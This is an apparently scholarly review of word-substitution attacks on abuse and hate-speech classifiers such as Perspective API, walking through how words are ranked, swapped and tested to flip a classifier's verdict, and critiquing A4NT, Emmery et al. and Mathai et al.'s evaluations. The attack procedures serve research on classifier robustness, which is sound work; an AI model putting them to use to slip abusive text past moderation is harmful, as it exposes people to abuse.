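# Word-substitution attacks on abuse and hate speech classifiers: the earlier work and how it was evaluated

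## What a word-substitution attack on an abuse classifier has to show

An abuse classifier is a model that labels or scores text as toxic, hateful, offensive or bullying. Publishers and platforms use these models to reject comments, send them to a human moderator, or warn the person typing. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the API's last day of service.

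A word-substitution attack replaces a few words in a message so that the classifier's output changes but people still read the message the same way. Researchers use these attacks to learn how much a classifier depends on particular words. People who want to post abuse can also use them to evade detection.

Two papers often cited in this literature attacked classifiers built for tasks other than detecting abuse. *A4NT* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2017; cited in later papers as Shetty et al., 2018) attacked classifiers that predict a blogger's age or gender, or whether a speech came from Barack Obama or Donald Trump, in order to protect authors' privacy. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (Mathai, Khare and colleagues, 2020) attacked sentiment classifiers, which sort film reviews into positive and negative.

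Both papers entered the abuse literature as points of comparison. In *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations*, Emmery, Kádár and colleagues (2022) swapped words in bullying messages and measured how similar the new messages were to the originals. They judged their similarity scores comparable to, and at times slightly better than, those of "previous lexical substitution work", in which they included these two papers. This comparison covers only similarity scores, so it gives no evidence about how toxicity or cyberbullying classifiers behave under attack.

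Emmery and colleagues used two such scores, METEOR and BERTScore. METEOR, which the two earlier papers also used, measures the overlap in words between two texts and also credits shared stems and synonyms. BERTScore matches the words of two texts by comparing their vectors, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each word in context.

### What the classifier puts out

Perspective returns a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, and further scores for attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The site's operator has to choose the threshold for acting on a score. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, the manual for a comment-section add-on, gives a default of 0.8, and the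 add-on rejects any comment that scores higher.

Judging an attack requires knowing the score at which a comment is rejected. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) lists real comments with the scores Perspective gave them at the time. A comment calling Trump voters morons scored 0.81 and "Screw you trump supporters" scored 0.79, so the default threshold would reject the first and publish the second. An attack that lowers a score by only 0.02 can therefore get a comment published, while a comment whose score falls from 0.97 to 0.82 would still be rejected.

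It is also unclear what a Perspective score measures. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues dispute this, arguing that the score does not correspond to severity, prevalence or agreement among annotators. They add that researchers choose thresholds study by study, often without reporting them. If they are right, a lower score after an attack does not mean that fewer people would object to the message.

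OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a model that returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each of thirteen categories. Its policy reserves "hate" for attacks on protected groups, so hateful content about groups that aren't protected, such as chess players, counts as harassment. A word swap could therefore change the category flag from hate to harassment while the overall flag stays on. Whether that is a successful attack depends on which output the study counts.

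### Why single words carry so much weight

A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. Some words occur mostly in the texts labelled abusive, so checking for them is an easy and usually accurate way to predict the label. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) used this to build a lexicon of toxic terms. It trained a logistic regression, a simple model that learns one weight per word and ignores word order, and took the 50,000 words with the strongest positive weights.

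Classifiers also learn accidental patterns in their training data. Abusive texts often name the group they target, so classifiers learn to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse. In early tests, Jigsaw found that its Perspective classifier scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services frequently relied on group terms such as "black". Hate speech models tested with *HateCheck* (2020), a suite of test sentences, showed the same reliance on particular terms. They did poorly on reclaimed slurs, negated hate and counter speech, meaning replies that challenge hate and often borrow its vocabulary.

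Larger models may share the weakness, but the evidence is thinner. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a harmless meme that two older image-and-text models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, labelled hateful, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". This is a single example, and the suggested cause is based on the explanations the models generated for their own labels.

All of these are false alarms. A substitution attack looks for the opposite error, because if a word can trigger a flag, removing it may remove the flag. That word need not be the insult. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) gives the example "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles", which a classifier correctly marked toxic. Replacing "observations" with "terms" changed the verdict to non-toxic, although "imbeciles" was still there.

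### Adversarial examples in text

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person still gets it right. The idea comes from image recognition, where a change to the pixels can be too small to see. Mathai and colleagues point out that changes to text can't be that small, because words are discrete and a reader can notice any typo or misfit word.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) therefore proposes a definition with two parts. The altered text must mislead the model, and it must satisfy a set of linguistic constraints that depend on the context. There are four kinds of constraint, which *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) puts in plain terms:

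- the meaning stays the same;
- the change introduces no grammatical errors;
- the two texts stay similar character by character;
- nothing looks suspicious, as a synonym from Shakespeare's English would in a modern academic paper.

For abuse, grammar is probably the least important of the four criteria, since many real insults are ungrammatical. Meaning is more important, but none of the four directly tests whether the text is still abusive.

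### The usual steps

In this invented example, a typical attack starts with the message "You park like a moron every single morning", which the classifier scores at 0.86, above its threshold of 0.8.

1. Rank the words. The attacker deletes one word at a time and records how far the output falls. This difference is the word's omission score: *o*(D) − *o*(D without the word), where *o* is the model's output for the label and D is the message. If the score drops to 0.15 without "moron" and to 0.85 without "morning", the omission scores are 0.71 and 0.01, and "moron" heads the list. (Emmery and colleagues compute the difference on the logit, the model's raw output before it becomes a probability.)
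2. Propose replacements. Candidates come from a thesaurus, from words with similar vectors, or from a language model that fills in the blank. For "moron" they might be "fool", "beginner", "genius" and "morons".
3. Filter them. A grammar check removes "morons". A similarity check ought to remove "genius", but opposites turn up in such similar contexts that it may not. Filters visibly change the output: in one example from *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024), the attack produced "bullocks" without a part-of-speech constraint and "lousy" with one.
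4. Test the result. The attacker runs the surviving candidates through the target classifier, the model whose errors the attack is meant to cause, and keeps one that changes the verdict. If none does, the search moves on to the next word in the ranking.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, a standard reference point for word-substitution attacks. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) still used it to test a detector of harmful chat dialogue. Emmery and colleagues built on a framework that extends TextFooler, but left out the selection in the last step. They kept replacements whether or not these changed any classifier's verdict, so they do not call the procedure an adversarial attack. Any drop in classifier performance that they report comes from varied wording alone, without a search for the worst case.

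### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, such as Furniturewala and Zubiaga's, the attacker has access to the model's internals. Their attack follows the gradient, the direction in which a change to the word vectors most increases the model's error, and then moves to the nearest real words. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and read the output, which may be a full score or only a label. Commercial moderation services allow only black-box access.

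A transfer attack assumes even less access, since the attacker cannot query the target. They instead train a stand-in classifier, called a substitute, find word changes that mislead it, and hope the same changes mislead the target. Transferability is the extent to which they do. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* argues that ordinary users are in roughly this position because they are unlikely to see weights or raw scores, but can see which posts a site flags and can download public datasets with toxicity labels. The toxic lexicon described above was built for this situation.

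A high white-box success rate shows that the tested model is vulnerable to word substitution. It is weak evidence of what an outsider could do to a live service unless the study also measured how well the attack transfers to other models.

Attacks also differ in what they change. A character-level attack misspells a word or swaps in a symbol. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* gives an example in which a look-alike Unicode character replaces one "t" in "traitors". Readers still see the same word, so keeping the meaning and the abuse takes almost no extra effort, but software can often reverse the change. A word-level attack substitutes correctly spelled words, so spelling correction can't restore the originals, but keeping the meaning is harder. Emmery and colleagues note that people can make such changes easily, but that automating them is much harder because the text has to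 stay toxic. Some studies combine the two types. Mathai and colleagues report one mode that only swaps words and another that also adds typing errors, and only the first is a word-substitution attack in the sense used here.

### The three requirements

A valid word-substitution attack on an abuse classifier has to show three things:

1. The prediction changed from correct to wrong.
2. The altered text means what the original meant (semantic preservation).
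3. People still judge the altered text abusive (abuse preservation).

The first requirement rules out abusive texts that the classifier had already missed. Studies usually report how often attacks meet it as an attack success rate, the share of attacked texts whose correct prediction becomes wrong, or as a fall in the true positive rate, the share of abusive texts that the classifier labels abusive. If a classifier catches 80 of 100 abusive messages and an attack makes it miss 40 of those, the true positive rate falls from 80% to 40%. The attack success rate is 50% in papers that divide by the 80 messages originally caught, and 40% in papers that divide by all 100.

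The parking message shows how the second and third requirements come apart.

| Altered message | Same meaning? | Still abusive? |
|---|---|---|
| You park like a fool every single morning | Yes | Yes, mildly |
| You park like a beginner every single morning | Largely: the driver parks badly | Hardly |
| You cook like a moron every single morning | No | Yes |

Each version keeps seven of the original eight words, so counting shared words cannot separate them. On a strict reading of "meaning", "beginner" already fails the second requirement, because contempt is part of what the first message means. But a rater who has to say whether two sentences are similar may well accept "beginner", and a similarity score does not measure contempt separately. An evaluation therefore needs to check separately whether the message is still abusive.

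It needs one all the more because the search favours candidates that remove the abuse. Step four keeps whatever the classifier stops flagging. A good classifier will still flag "fool" but not "beginner", so the attack will return "beginner" and record a success. But the new verdict is correct, so the attack fails the first requirement as well as the third. Emmery and colleagues give the same warning about their own figures, noting that a lower true positive rate might mean that the altered message is no longer toxic.

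*Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) covers software that rewrites toxic comments as civil ones. Like an attack, this software uses a classifier's output to guide its edits, and the paper concedes that a dishonest user could use it to generate attacks. An edit is an attack rather than a repair if the rewritten comment is still abusive, but the classifier's score is the same in both cases.

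Rewriting a blog doesn't change its author's age, so a classifier that switches from the right age group to the wrong one after the rewrite has certainly made an error. But abuse is a property of the message itself, so any edit could change the correct label. Although the technique in *A4NT* is easy to apply to cyberbullying, its way of counting successes is valid there only if someone checks the labels of the edited messages.

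That check has to involve people, because automatic filters have not proved reliable. Human surveys in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* found that the output of two leading synonym attacks often failed to keep the meaning. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) uses a design that would suit abuse well. Participants classify both original and altered texts, and a statistical difference in their accuracy indicates that a significant portion of the altered texts is invalid. The originals are needed for comparison because readers also disagree about whether unaltered messages are abusive.

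## Shetty et al. (2018): rewriting text to hide an author's age, gender or identity

Writing style can reveal a person's age or gender even in an anonymous post. A4NT (Adversarial Author Attribute Anonymity Neural Translation), which Shetty and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2018, rewrites a text so that a classifier gets such a trait wrong. It is meant for people who have already removed names, postcodes and other obvious clues, and want protection from analysis of their writing style. Someone trying to evade an abuse classifier faces a similar technical problem, though with a very different motive.

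### How A4NT rewrites a sentence

With enough pairs of sentences that have the same content in teenage and adult style, one could train an ordinary translation system to turn one style into the other. Such pairs hardly exist. Shetty and colleagues therefore used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces text, another classifies it, and the two train against each other. To make a teenager's sentence look adult, A4NT works as follows:

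1. An encoder reads the sentence word by word and turns it into a list of numbers of fixed length.
2. A decoder writes a new sentence from this list, one word at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability and draws the next word accordingly. Each direction, teenager to adult and adult to teenager, has its own decoder, but the two share an encoder.
3. An attribute classifier estimates the probability that an adult wrote the new sentence.
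4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to raise this probability. It also adjusts the classifier to lower it for rewritten sentences and raise it for real adult ones. The two adjustments alternate, one small batch of sentences at a time.

Step four needs a gradient from the classifier back to the decoder, but choosing a word is a discrete step that has no gradient. During training, the system therefore passes on a weighted mixture of words instead of a single word, a technique called the Gumbel-softmax approximation.

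*Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) describes A4NT as needing white-box access to the adversary's classifier, because training uses the classifier's gradient. Shetty and colleagues, however, assume that the user cannot see the adversary's model, trains their own classifier, and relies on the changes transferring to the adversary's model. In the terms used for abuse classifiers, the user's classifier is a substitute.

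A4NT doesn't rank words by importance or look up synonyms, and it can rewrite the whole sentence. In practice, it often only swaps a word or short phrase. Among the published examples, "yeh" becomes "alas" and "funnily enough" becomes "haha besides", while the rest of the sentence stays the same. This is why later work could compare it with lexical substitution. Two likely reasons for the small edits are that the network learned to copy its input before the adversarial training began and that the training penalises changes of meaning.

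### The three losses

A network that only had to satisfy the classifier could answer every input with the same adult-sounding sentence. A4NT therefore minimises a weighted sum of three losses, numbers that are high when the output is bad in some respect:

*L*(total) = *w*₁ · *L*(style) + *w*₂ · *L*(meaning) + *w*₃ · *L*(fluency)

The style loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the classifier's probability that the new sentence belongs to the target group. It falls from about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1 to about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. The fluency loss is the negative log of the new sentence's probability under a language model trained on the target group's writing, so broken grammar raises it. Shetty and colleagues weighted the three terms to be roughly equal when training began.

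For the meaning loss they tried two versions. One measures how easily the original can be reconstructed from the rewritten text. The network for the opposite direction reads the new sentence, and the loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the original:

*L*(meaning) = −log [ *p*(word 1) × *p*(word 2) × … × *p*(word *n*) ]

Here *p*(word *i*) is the probability of the original's *i*-th word. Suppose "i love my wife" has become "i love my crush", and the reverse network gives each of the first three words a probability of 0.9. The loss is about 1.0 if it gives "wife" a probability of 0.5, and about 3.3 if it gives "wife" 0.05.

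The example also shows a weakness of the loss, which measures whether the original can be recovered rather than whether the meaning stays the same. If A4NT regularly turns an adult's "wife" into "crush" and a teenager's "crush" into "wife", the reverse network can easily restore "wife", so the loss stays low even though the rewritten sentence describes a different relationship.

The other version compares sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate pre-trained model assigns to whole sentences so that similar meanings get similar lists. The loss adds up the absolute differences between the two lists:

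*L*(meaning) = Σ | *F*(original) − *F*(rewritten) |

*F*, the embedding model, was trained on a public dataset of sentence pairs because the blogs and speeches had no labels for similarity of meaning.

### How far the classifiers fell

The blog corpus contains 19,320 documents with about 3.4 million sentences, and each document holds all the posts of one author. Shetty and colleagues used it to hide authors' gender and age, with age divided into teenagers (13 to 18) and adults (23 to 45). The speech corpus contains 372 speeches by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, with about 65,000 sentences. They replaced the names of people and organisations in the speeches with general labels so that neither the classifier nor A4NT could rely on them.

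Shetty et al. measured the classifier with the F1 score, which combines precision (of the texts given a label, the share that should have it) and recall (of the texts that should have the label, the share that are given it). A perfect classifier scores 1. Random guessing on whole documents scores 0.54 for age, 0.50 for gender and 0.61 for the speeches. They measured similarity to the original text with METEOR, on which an exact copy scores 1.

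| Text given to the classifier | Age: F1 | Age: METEOR | Gender: F1 | Gender: METEOR | Speeches: F1 | Speeches: METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Autoencoder (no adversarial training) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| A4NT, embedding loss | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| A4NT, reconstruction loss | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
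| A4NT, reconstruction and fluency losses | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

For age, the versions that misled the classifier most also changed the text most. Later work on cyberbullying used the METEOR scores as a benchmark, but they are averages over sentences of very uneven difficulty. Shetty and colleagues found that METEOR was high for sentences the classifier already got wrong, which A4NT had little need to change, and lower for those it classified correctly with confidence. An attack on an abuse classifier only needs to change messages the classifier gets right, so the average of 0.69 is probably too high a benchmark for such attacks.

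A4NT's perfect result on the speeches, an F1 of 0.00, is the least impressive one in the table. An autoencoder, here a network trained only to copy the other politician's sentences, brought F1 down to 0.12 without any adversarial training. Its METEOR score of 0.32 suggests that it did so by losing most of the original wording. A4NT's METEOR scores on the speeches are about as low, so its result may be due more to damaged text than to skilful disguise.

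All the F1 scores in the table are for whole documents. The classifier sums its log-probabilities over all of an author's sentences, so many small shifts can reverse the final label. On single sentences, the three versions of A4NT lowered the age classifier's F1 from 0.74 to 0.43, 0.49 and 0.54, with chance again at 0.54. These smaller drops are more relevant to abuse classifiers because an abusive comment is often only a sentence or two long.

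Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, independently tested the age model that Shetty's team had released and found even smaller effects. They ran it against three classifiers, one sentence at a time, and accuracy fell by between 5 and 11 percentage points. Accuracy had little room to fall, since the classifiers classified only 59% to 63% of the original sentences correctly.

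Shetty and colleagues also argue that rewriting for privacy should aim to bring the classifier's score down to chance level, not to zero. If a classifier with two labels is always wrong, an adversary who notices the rewriting can reverse every answer and recover the truth, whereas answers at chance level carry no information. By this argument, the version that reduced the age classifier's score to 0.08 protects its users less well against such an adversary than one that reduced it to 0.54 would. The argument does not apply to moderation, because a platform that reversed all its verdicts would mislabel every unaltered message.

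### Ten classifiers that A4NT had not seen

Shetty and colleagues trained ten more age classifiers with different architectures and sizes to test whether the changes transfer to other classifiers. These had a mean document F1 of 0.85 on the original blogs. A4NT lowered the mean to 0.19 with the embedding loss, to 0.41 with the reconstruction loss and to 0.53 with the fluency loss added. They conclude that A4NT brings unseen classifiers down to chance level.

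That is true of the mean, but an adversary would choose the best classifier available. The best of the ten still scored 0.58 and 0.62 against the two versions that used the reconstruction loss, somewhat above the chance level of 0.54. The version with the embedding loss held the best classifier to 0.31, but its METEOR score was only 0.40.

The ten classifiers also resembled the original one in that all were networks trained for the blog-age task. An attacker who does not know what data the target was trained on has a harder job. Results on the speeches suggest that even a change of architecture can make the attack much less effective. When Gröndahl and Asokan tested the released speech model, it reduced the accuracy of a recurrent network, the type A4NT had trained against, by 53 percentage points. It reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network, which responds to short runs of words,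 by 7 points, though that network had started at only 64%.

Adversaries have also changed since then, and recent work no longer assumes a classifier trained for one trait. For its evaluation, *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) prompts a large language model to reason through someone's Reddit comments and give its three best guesses. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) uses a similar prompt for traits including age, gender and place of birth, and notes that these models can combine weak clues scattered across a text. A4NT's results on ten small networks give little idea of how it would do against such a model.

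### What the human studies measured

Because METEOR only partly agrees with human judgement, Shetty and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Both studies used the same 745 random sentences from the blogs.

In the ranking study, three annotators saw each original sentence with the outputs of several systems, and each picked the output closest in meaning. The majority choice won, and Shetty and colleagues dropped cases without a majority. A system that returned the sentence unchanged ranked first without human judgement.

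They compared the three versions of A4NT at matched levels of concealment, which they could adjust by drawing several outputs per sentence and choosing among them. With the classifier's F1 at 0.5, the version with the fluency loss ranked first in 50.74% of cases, against 31.68% for the reconstruction loss alone and 15.03% for the embedding loss. They then compared the winner with Google's translation service, which had taken the sentences through German and French and back into English. A4NT ranked first in 59.46% of cases and Google in 43.76%. (Ties let the figures add up to more than 100%.)

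These percentages measure how often annotators preferred an output to the alternatives, not how often it preserved the meaning. An annotator has to pick one output even if all of them changed the meaning, and if all of them preserved it, all but one may still lose. The study can therefore show that the fluency loss helped, but a result of 50.74% is compatible with almost any share of sentences keeping their meaning. Dropping the undecided cases makes that share even harder to estimate, because the outputs in those cases may have been equally good or equally bad.

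The rating study came closer to an absolute measure. Annotators rated each output's similarity to the original from 0 to 5, where 5 means the sentences are equivalent, 4 means unimportant details differ, and 3 means some important information differs or is missing. A4NT averaged 4.51 and Google 4.16. Most ratings lay between 4 and 5, but the paper doesn't report what share of sentences scored above a given threshold. The averages don't show this, because a mean of 4.5 can come from equal numbers of fours and fives or from nine fives for every zero.

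Unchanged outputs again distort the result, because each automatically received a 5. Three ratings for every output of both systems would make 4,470 ratings, but the eighteen annotators rated about 176 sentences each, or roughly 3,170 in all. If unchanged outputs explain the gap, there were about 430 of them. Shetty and colleagues note that A4NT left many more sentences unchanged than Google did. If A4NT copied half of its 745 sentences, the ones it altered received an average rating of about 4.0.

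The comparison with Google also used a mild setting. The classifier's F1 was 0.79 on A4NT's output, against about 0.9 on the originals, so the highly rated text had mostly failed to hide the authors' ages.

Gröndahl and Asokan judged 100 outputs of the released age model by hand and accepted 44% as paraphrases of the original, but only 2% once they excluded exact copies. For the speeches, they accepted 6% with copies included. They also asked 20 participants to rate altered sentences from restaurant reviews, again from 0 to 5 but this time without exact copies. A4NT averaged 1.7, and only 20% of its sentences scored 4 or more.

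The copies probably don't account for the whole drop from 4.51 to 1.7. The reviews were a new kind of text for A4NT, so Gröndahl and Asokan had to retrain it, and their hardware limited the adversarial stage to 100,000 sentences. They were also promoting a competing system, ParChoice, and judged the paraphrases themselves, although independent participants gave the 1.7. Even so, the 2% is hard to dismiss, because it comes from the model that Shetty's team trained and released.

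Neither of the original studies is relevant to abuse. Shetty and colleagues screened the sentences by hand so that annotators saw nothing obviously offensive, which removed the kind of text an abuse classifier is meant to catch. They also did not ask whether one sentence was more hostile than the other.

### "Wife" becomes "crush"

Shetty and colleagues openly report the system's failures. When an adult wrote "i'd tell my wife how much i love her", A4NT changed "wife" to "crush", and the classifier's score for "adult" dropped from 0.96 to 0.06. In a teenager's "interesting day at skool", it changed "at skool" to "at wedding". They found similar swaps between "school" and "work" and between "mum" and "wife", in both directions.

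The rewritten speeches were worse. A4NT turned Obama's "that's how our democracy works" into "that's how our horrible horrible trade deals". Shetty and colleagues suspect that the two speakers' styles were so distinctive, and the dataset so small, that only drastic changes could mislead the classifier. In their survey *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), Gröndahl and Asokan objected that even A4NT's published examples often change the meaning drastically, and that such a system is unreliable in real use however well it misleads the classifier.

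Shetty et al. reply that some content words reveal the author's trait by themselves, so there is no obvious way to hide it without changing those words. This is reasonable for "wife", since a teenager is unlikely to have one and any faithful synonym would reveal as much. A user who cares about anonymity may accept a false detail in exchange for it.

But the reply doesn't cover every failure. A4NT also changed "i do believe all you need is love" to "i dont think all you need is love". The belief reveals nothing obvious about the writer's age, yet the new sentence means the opposite. Six of its eight words are unchanged, and METEOR rewards such matches. The reply also doesn't help someone attacking an abuse classifier, because removing the abuse itself doesn't count as a success.

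### Emmery et al. (2018): neutral style instead of a swapped one

In *Style Obfuscation by Invariance*, Emmery, Manjavacas and Chrupała (2018) started from the "skool" example and argued that such errors follow from how A4NT frames the task. The easiest way for a system to make a man's text look like a woman's is to swap a few strongly gendered content words, such as "wife" for "husband". The words in each pair also lie close together in the vector spaces that language systems use, so automatic similarity scores may not reflect the change of meaning.

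Their alternative aims for text with no recognisable style. The system again has an encoder and a decoder, but the classifier takes the encoder's list of numbers as input instead of the finished sentence. During training, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder. The classifier learns to predict the style from the list, and the reversed gradient trains the encoder to leave the style out.

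They tested this on five English versions of the Bible, which word the same verses in different styles, but not on age or gender. A classifier identified the version of an unaltered verse with 86.6% accuracy, against 20% by chance. To measure how well the rewriting preserved meaning, they used METEOR, BLEU (which counts shared sequences of words) and Word Mover's Distance (which measures how far the words of one sentence have to move in vector space to match those of another).

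The evaluation also used four human raters with a background in linguistics, who compared 20 original verses with the output of each of three models. They scored meaning as 1 if it was broken, 2 if it had changed slightly, and 3 if it was intact. They scored grammar and the amount of change separately.

| Model | METEOR (0–100) | Classifier accuracy, points from chance | Meaning (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
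| Translation into another version's style | 30.5 | −12.0 | 1.88 |
| Neutral style | 38.1 | +18.3 | 2.12 |
| Neutral style with random noise added | 29.1 | +4.6 | 1.35 |

The neutral model preserved meaning best but hid the style least. Adding noise to the encoder's list reduced the classifier to near-chance accuracy, but the text lost most of its meaning. Emmery and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between concealment and quality, and A4NT's results on age show the same pattern.

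The translation model and the noisy one had almost the same METEOR score, 30.5 and 29.1, but people rated their outputs 1.88 and 1.35 for meaning. The size of that gap is uncertain because there were only 20 verses per model. Still, the METEOR scores barely reflected how much more damage one model had done than the other, and the raters could score meaning separately from grammar and the number of changed words.

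## Mathai et al. (2020): genetic search for word swaps in film reviews

A4NT uses a trained network to write each new sentence from scratch. In November 2020, Mathai and colleagues at IBM Research published an attack that instead edits the original text. It tries many combinations of word swaps and looks for those that change the classifier's output a lot while changing little else. They attacked sentiment classifiers and used no abusive text in their experiments.

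Many earlier attacks aimed only to make the classifier output a wrong label. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) argues that such attacks often produce texts that differ obviously from the original. Like Mathai et al. (2020), it makes similarity to the original one of the goals of the search.

### How the search works

A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection. It scores a population of candidate texts, combines and alters the best of them, and repeats. In this attack the steps are as follows:

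1. Seed the population. The program puts the text in lower case, strips the punctuation and picks out the most important words. It looks up near neighbours of each word in GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from which words occur together, and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.6 (identical directions score 1). Because opposites can be near neighbours in GloVe too, a substitute must also score above 0.6 in a second, "counter-fitted" space, which pulls synonyms together and pushes opposites apart. The program forms all combinations of original words and substitutes and draws 64 of them at random.
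2. Mutate the candidates. One tool, the GloVe mutator, swaps in further neighbours from the counter-fitted space. The alternative is the sequence mutator, a network trained to reproduce the sentence it reads. Its most probable output is usually the sentence itself, but its next four guesses differ from it in one or two words, and the program samples from these five.
3. Score every candidate on the three objectives described below.
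4. Choose parents in tournaments. A candidate beats its opponent if it is at least as good on all three objectives. If neither is, the one with fewer close rivals wins, which keeps the population varied.
5. Cross the parents. The program picks a random position and exchanges everything after it between the two texts. It stores each candidate in a mutated and an unmutated form, so two parents produce four children.
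6. Keep the best 64 of the parents and children, and return to step two. The search ends after 60 rounds, or earlier if the population stops changing.

Step one differs from the typical attack, which deletes words and watches the target's output. Mathai's team instead found the important words with InferSent, a general-purpose network that turns sentences into vectors. The target classifier comes in only at step three, through the first objective:

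*f*₁ = | model(candidate) − model(original) |

*f*₂ = (*n* − *k*) / (*n* + *k*), if *k* of the text's *n* words differ

*f*₃ = cos( InferSent(original), InferSent(candidate) )

The first objective is the absolute change in the classifier's probability, so it also rewards changes in the wrong direction. Suppose the classifier gives a positive review a 0.60 probability of being positive. A candidate that raises this to 0.95 scores 0.35, even though it makes the classifier more confident in the correct label. A candidate that lowers it to 0.45 changes the predicted label but scores only 0.15. This can matter only when the classifier's initial confidence is low.

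The second objective, the positional Jaccard coefficient, measures how many words stay the same in the same position. Swapping one word in the eight-word parking message gives a score of 7/9, or 0.78, whatever the new word means. Only the third objective, the cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors, can reflect meaning.

A4NT added up its losses with fixed weights. Here the objectives stay separate, so the final population contains a range of compromises, from bold changes to cautious ones. To pick a single output, Mathai and colleagues used this formula:

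score = (*f*₂ × *f*₃) / *L*^1.2

*L* is the loss of OpenAI's first GPT language model, which is lower for more fluent text. For example, a candidate with a word overlap of 0.79, a sentence similarity of 0.95 and a loss of 5.9 scores 0.089. A candidate with the same overlap, a similarity of 0.90 and a loss of 5.0 scores higher, at 0.103, despite being less similar to the original. The formula has no term for the classifier's output, so it makes sense only for comparing candidates that have already changed the classifier's decision, since otherwise the unchanged original would usually score highest.

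The attack has two modes. The words-only mode is described above. The other mode also adds typing errors to fewer than 10% of the words in half the population. Each error either swaps two adjacent letters or replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key.

Both modes are black-box attacks, but they need the classifier's probability, not just its label. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *LBA* that most commercial services don't return this probability, and that sending many similar queries costs money and can expose the attacker. If Mathai et al.'s attack scores 64 new candidates in each of its 60 rounds, it makes about 3,800 queries for one text.

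### Success rates with and without typing errors

The three targets were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in order. The char-LSTM reads letters, the word-LSTM reads whole words, and the elmo-LSTM reads both. Mathai and colleagues trained each on two public datasets, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB, which contains whole reviews. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) report average lengths of 17 words for SST and 234 for IMDB in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*. Before the attack, the classifiers correctly classified 75% to 87% of the SST sentences and 87% to 92% of the IMDB reviews. The attack covered the SST test set and 1,000 IMDB reviews.

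The only baseline was DeepWordBug, a character-level attack that Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. It ranks the words by importance and misspells the top ones, for example turning "artist" into "artsit". A classifier that looks words up in a dictionary treats "artsit" as an unknown word.

The table gives attack success rates in percent. (The paper leaves it unclear whether texts that a classifier already got wrong count as successes.)

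| Classifier | Words only, GloVe mutator | Words only, sequence mutator | With typing errors, sequence mutator | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, char-LSTM | 52.61 | 63.68 | 73.67 | 42.29 |
| SST, word-LSTM | 37.05 | 47.40 | 63.52 | 52.21 |
| SST, elmo-LSTM | 28.20 | 39.80 | 59.82 | 37.31 |
| SST, average | 39.29 | 50.29 | 65.67 | 43.93 |
| IMDB, char-LSTM | 30.10 | 34.82 | 39.50 | 14.70 |
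| IMDB, word-LSTM | 19.70 | 23.58 | 42.70 | 24.90 |
| IMDB, elmo-LSTM | 17.29 | 22.71 | 27.15 | 14.70 |
| IMDB, average | 22.36 | 27.04 | 36.45 | 18.10 |

The averages in the abstract, 65.67% for SST and 36.45% for IMDB, come from the mode with typing errors. Word swaps alone reached 50.29% and 27.04% at best, which reduces the advantage over DeepWordBug from 49% to 14% on SST and from 101% to 49% on IMDB. Mathai and colleagues' claim that they improved on DeepWordBug in all experiments holds only with typing errors. With word swaps alone, their attack did worse than DeepWordBug against the word-LSTM on both datasets.

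The attack did change fewer words than DeepWordBug. On SST it replaced an average of 1.8 to 2.4 words per sentence, depending on the classifier, against about 5.9 for DeepWordBug. On IMDB it replaced 11 to 14.5 per review, against nearly 20. A misspelling counts the same as a synonym in these figures, although a reader can usually still recognise the misspelt word.

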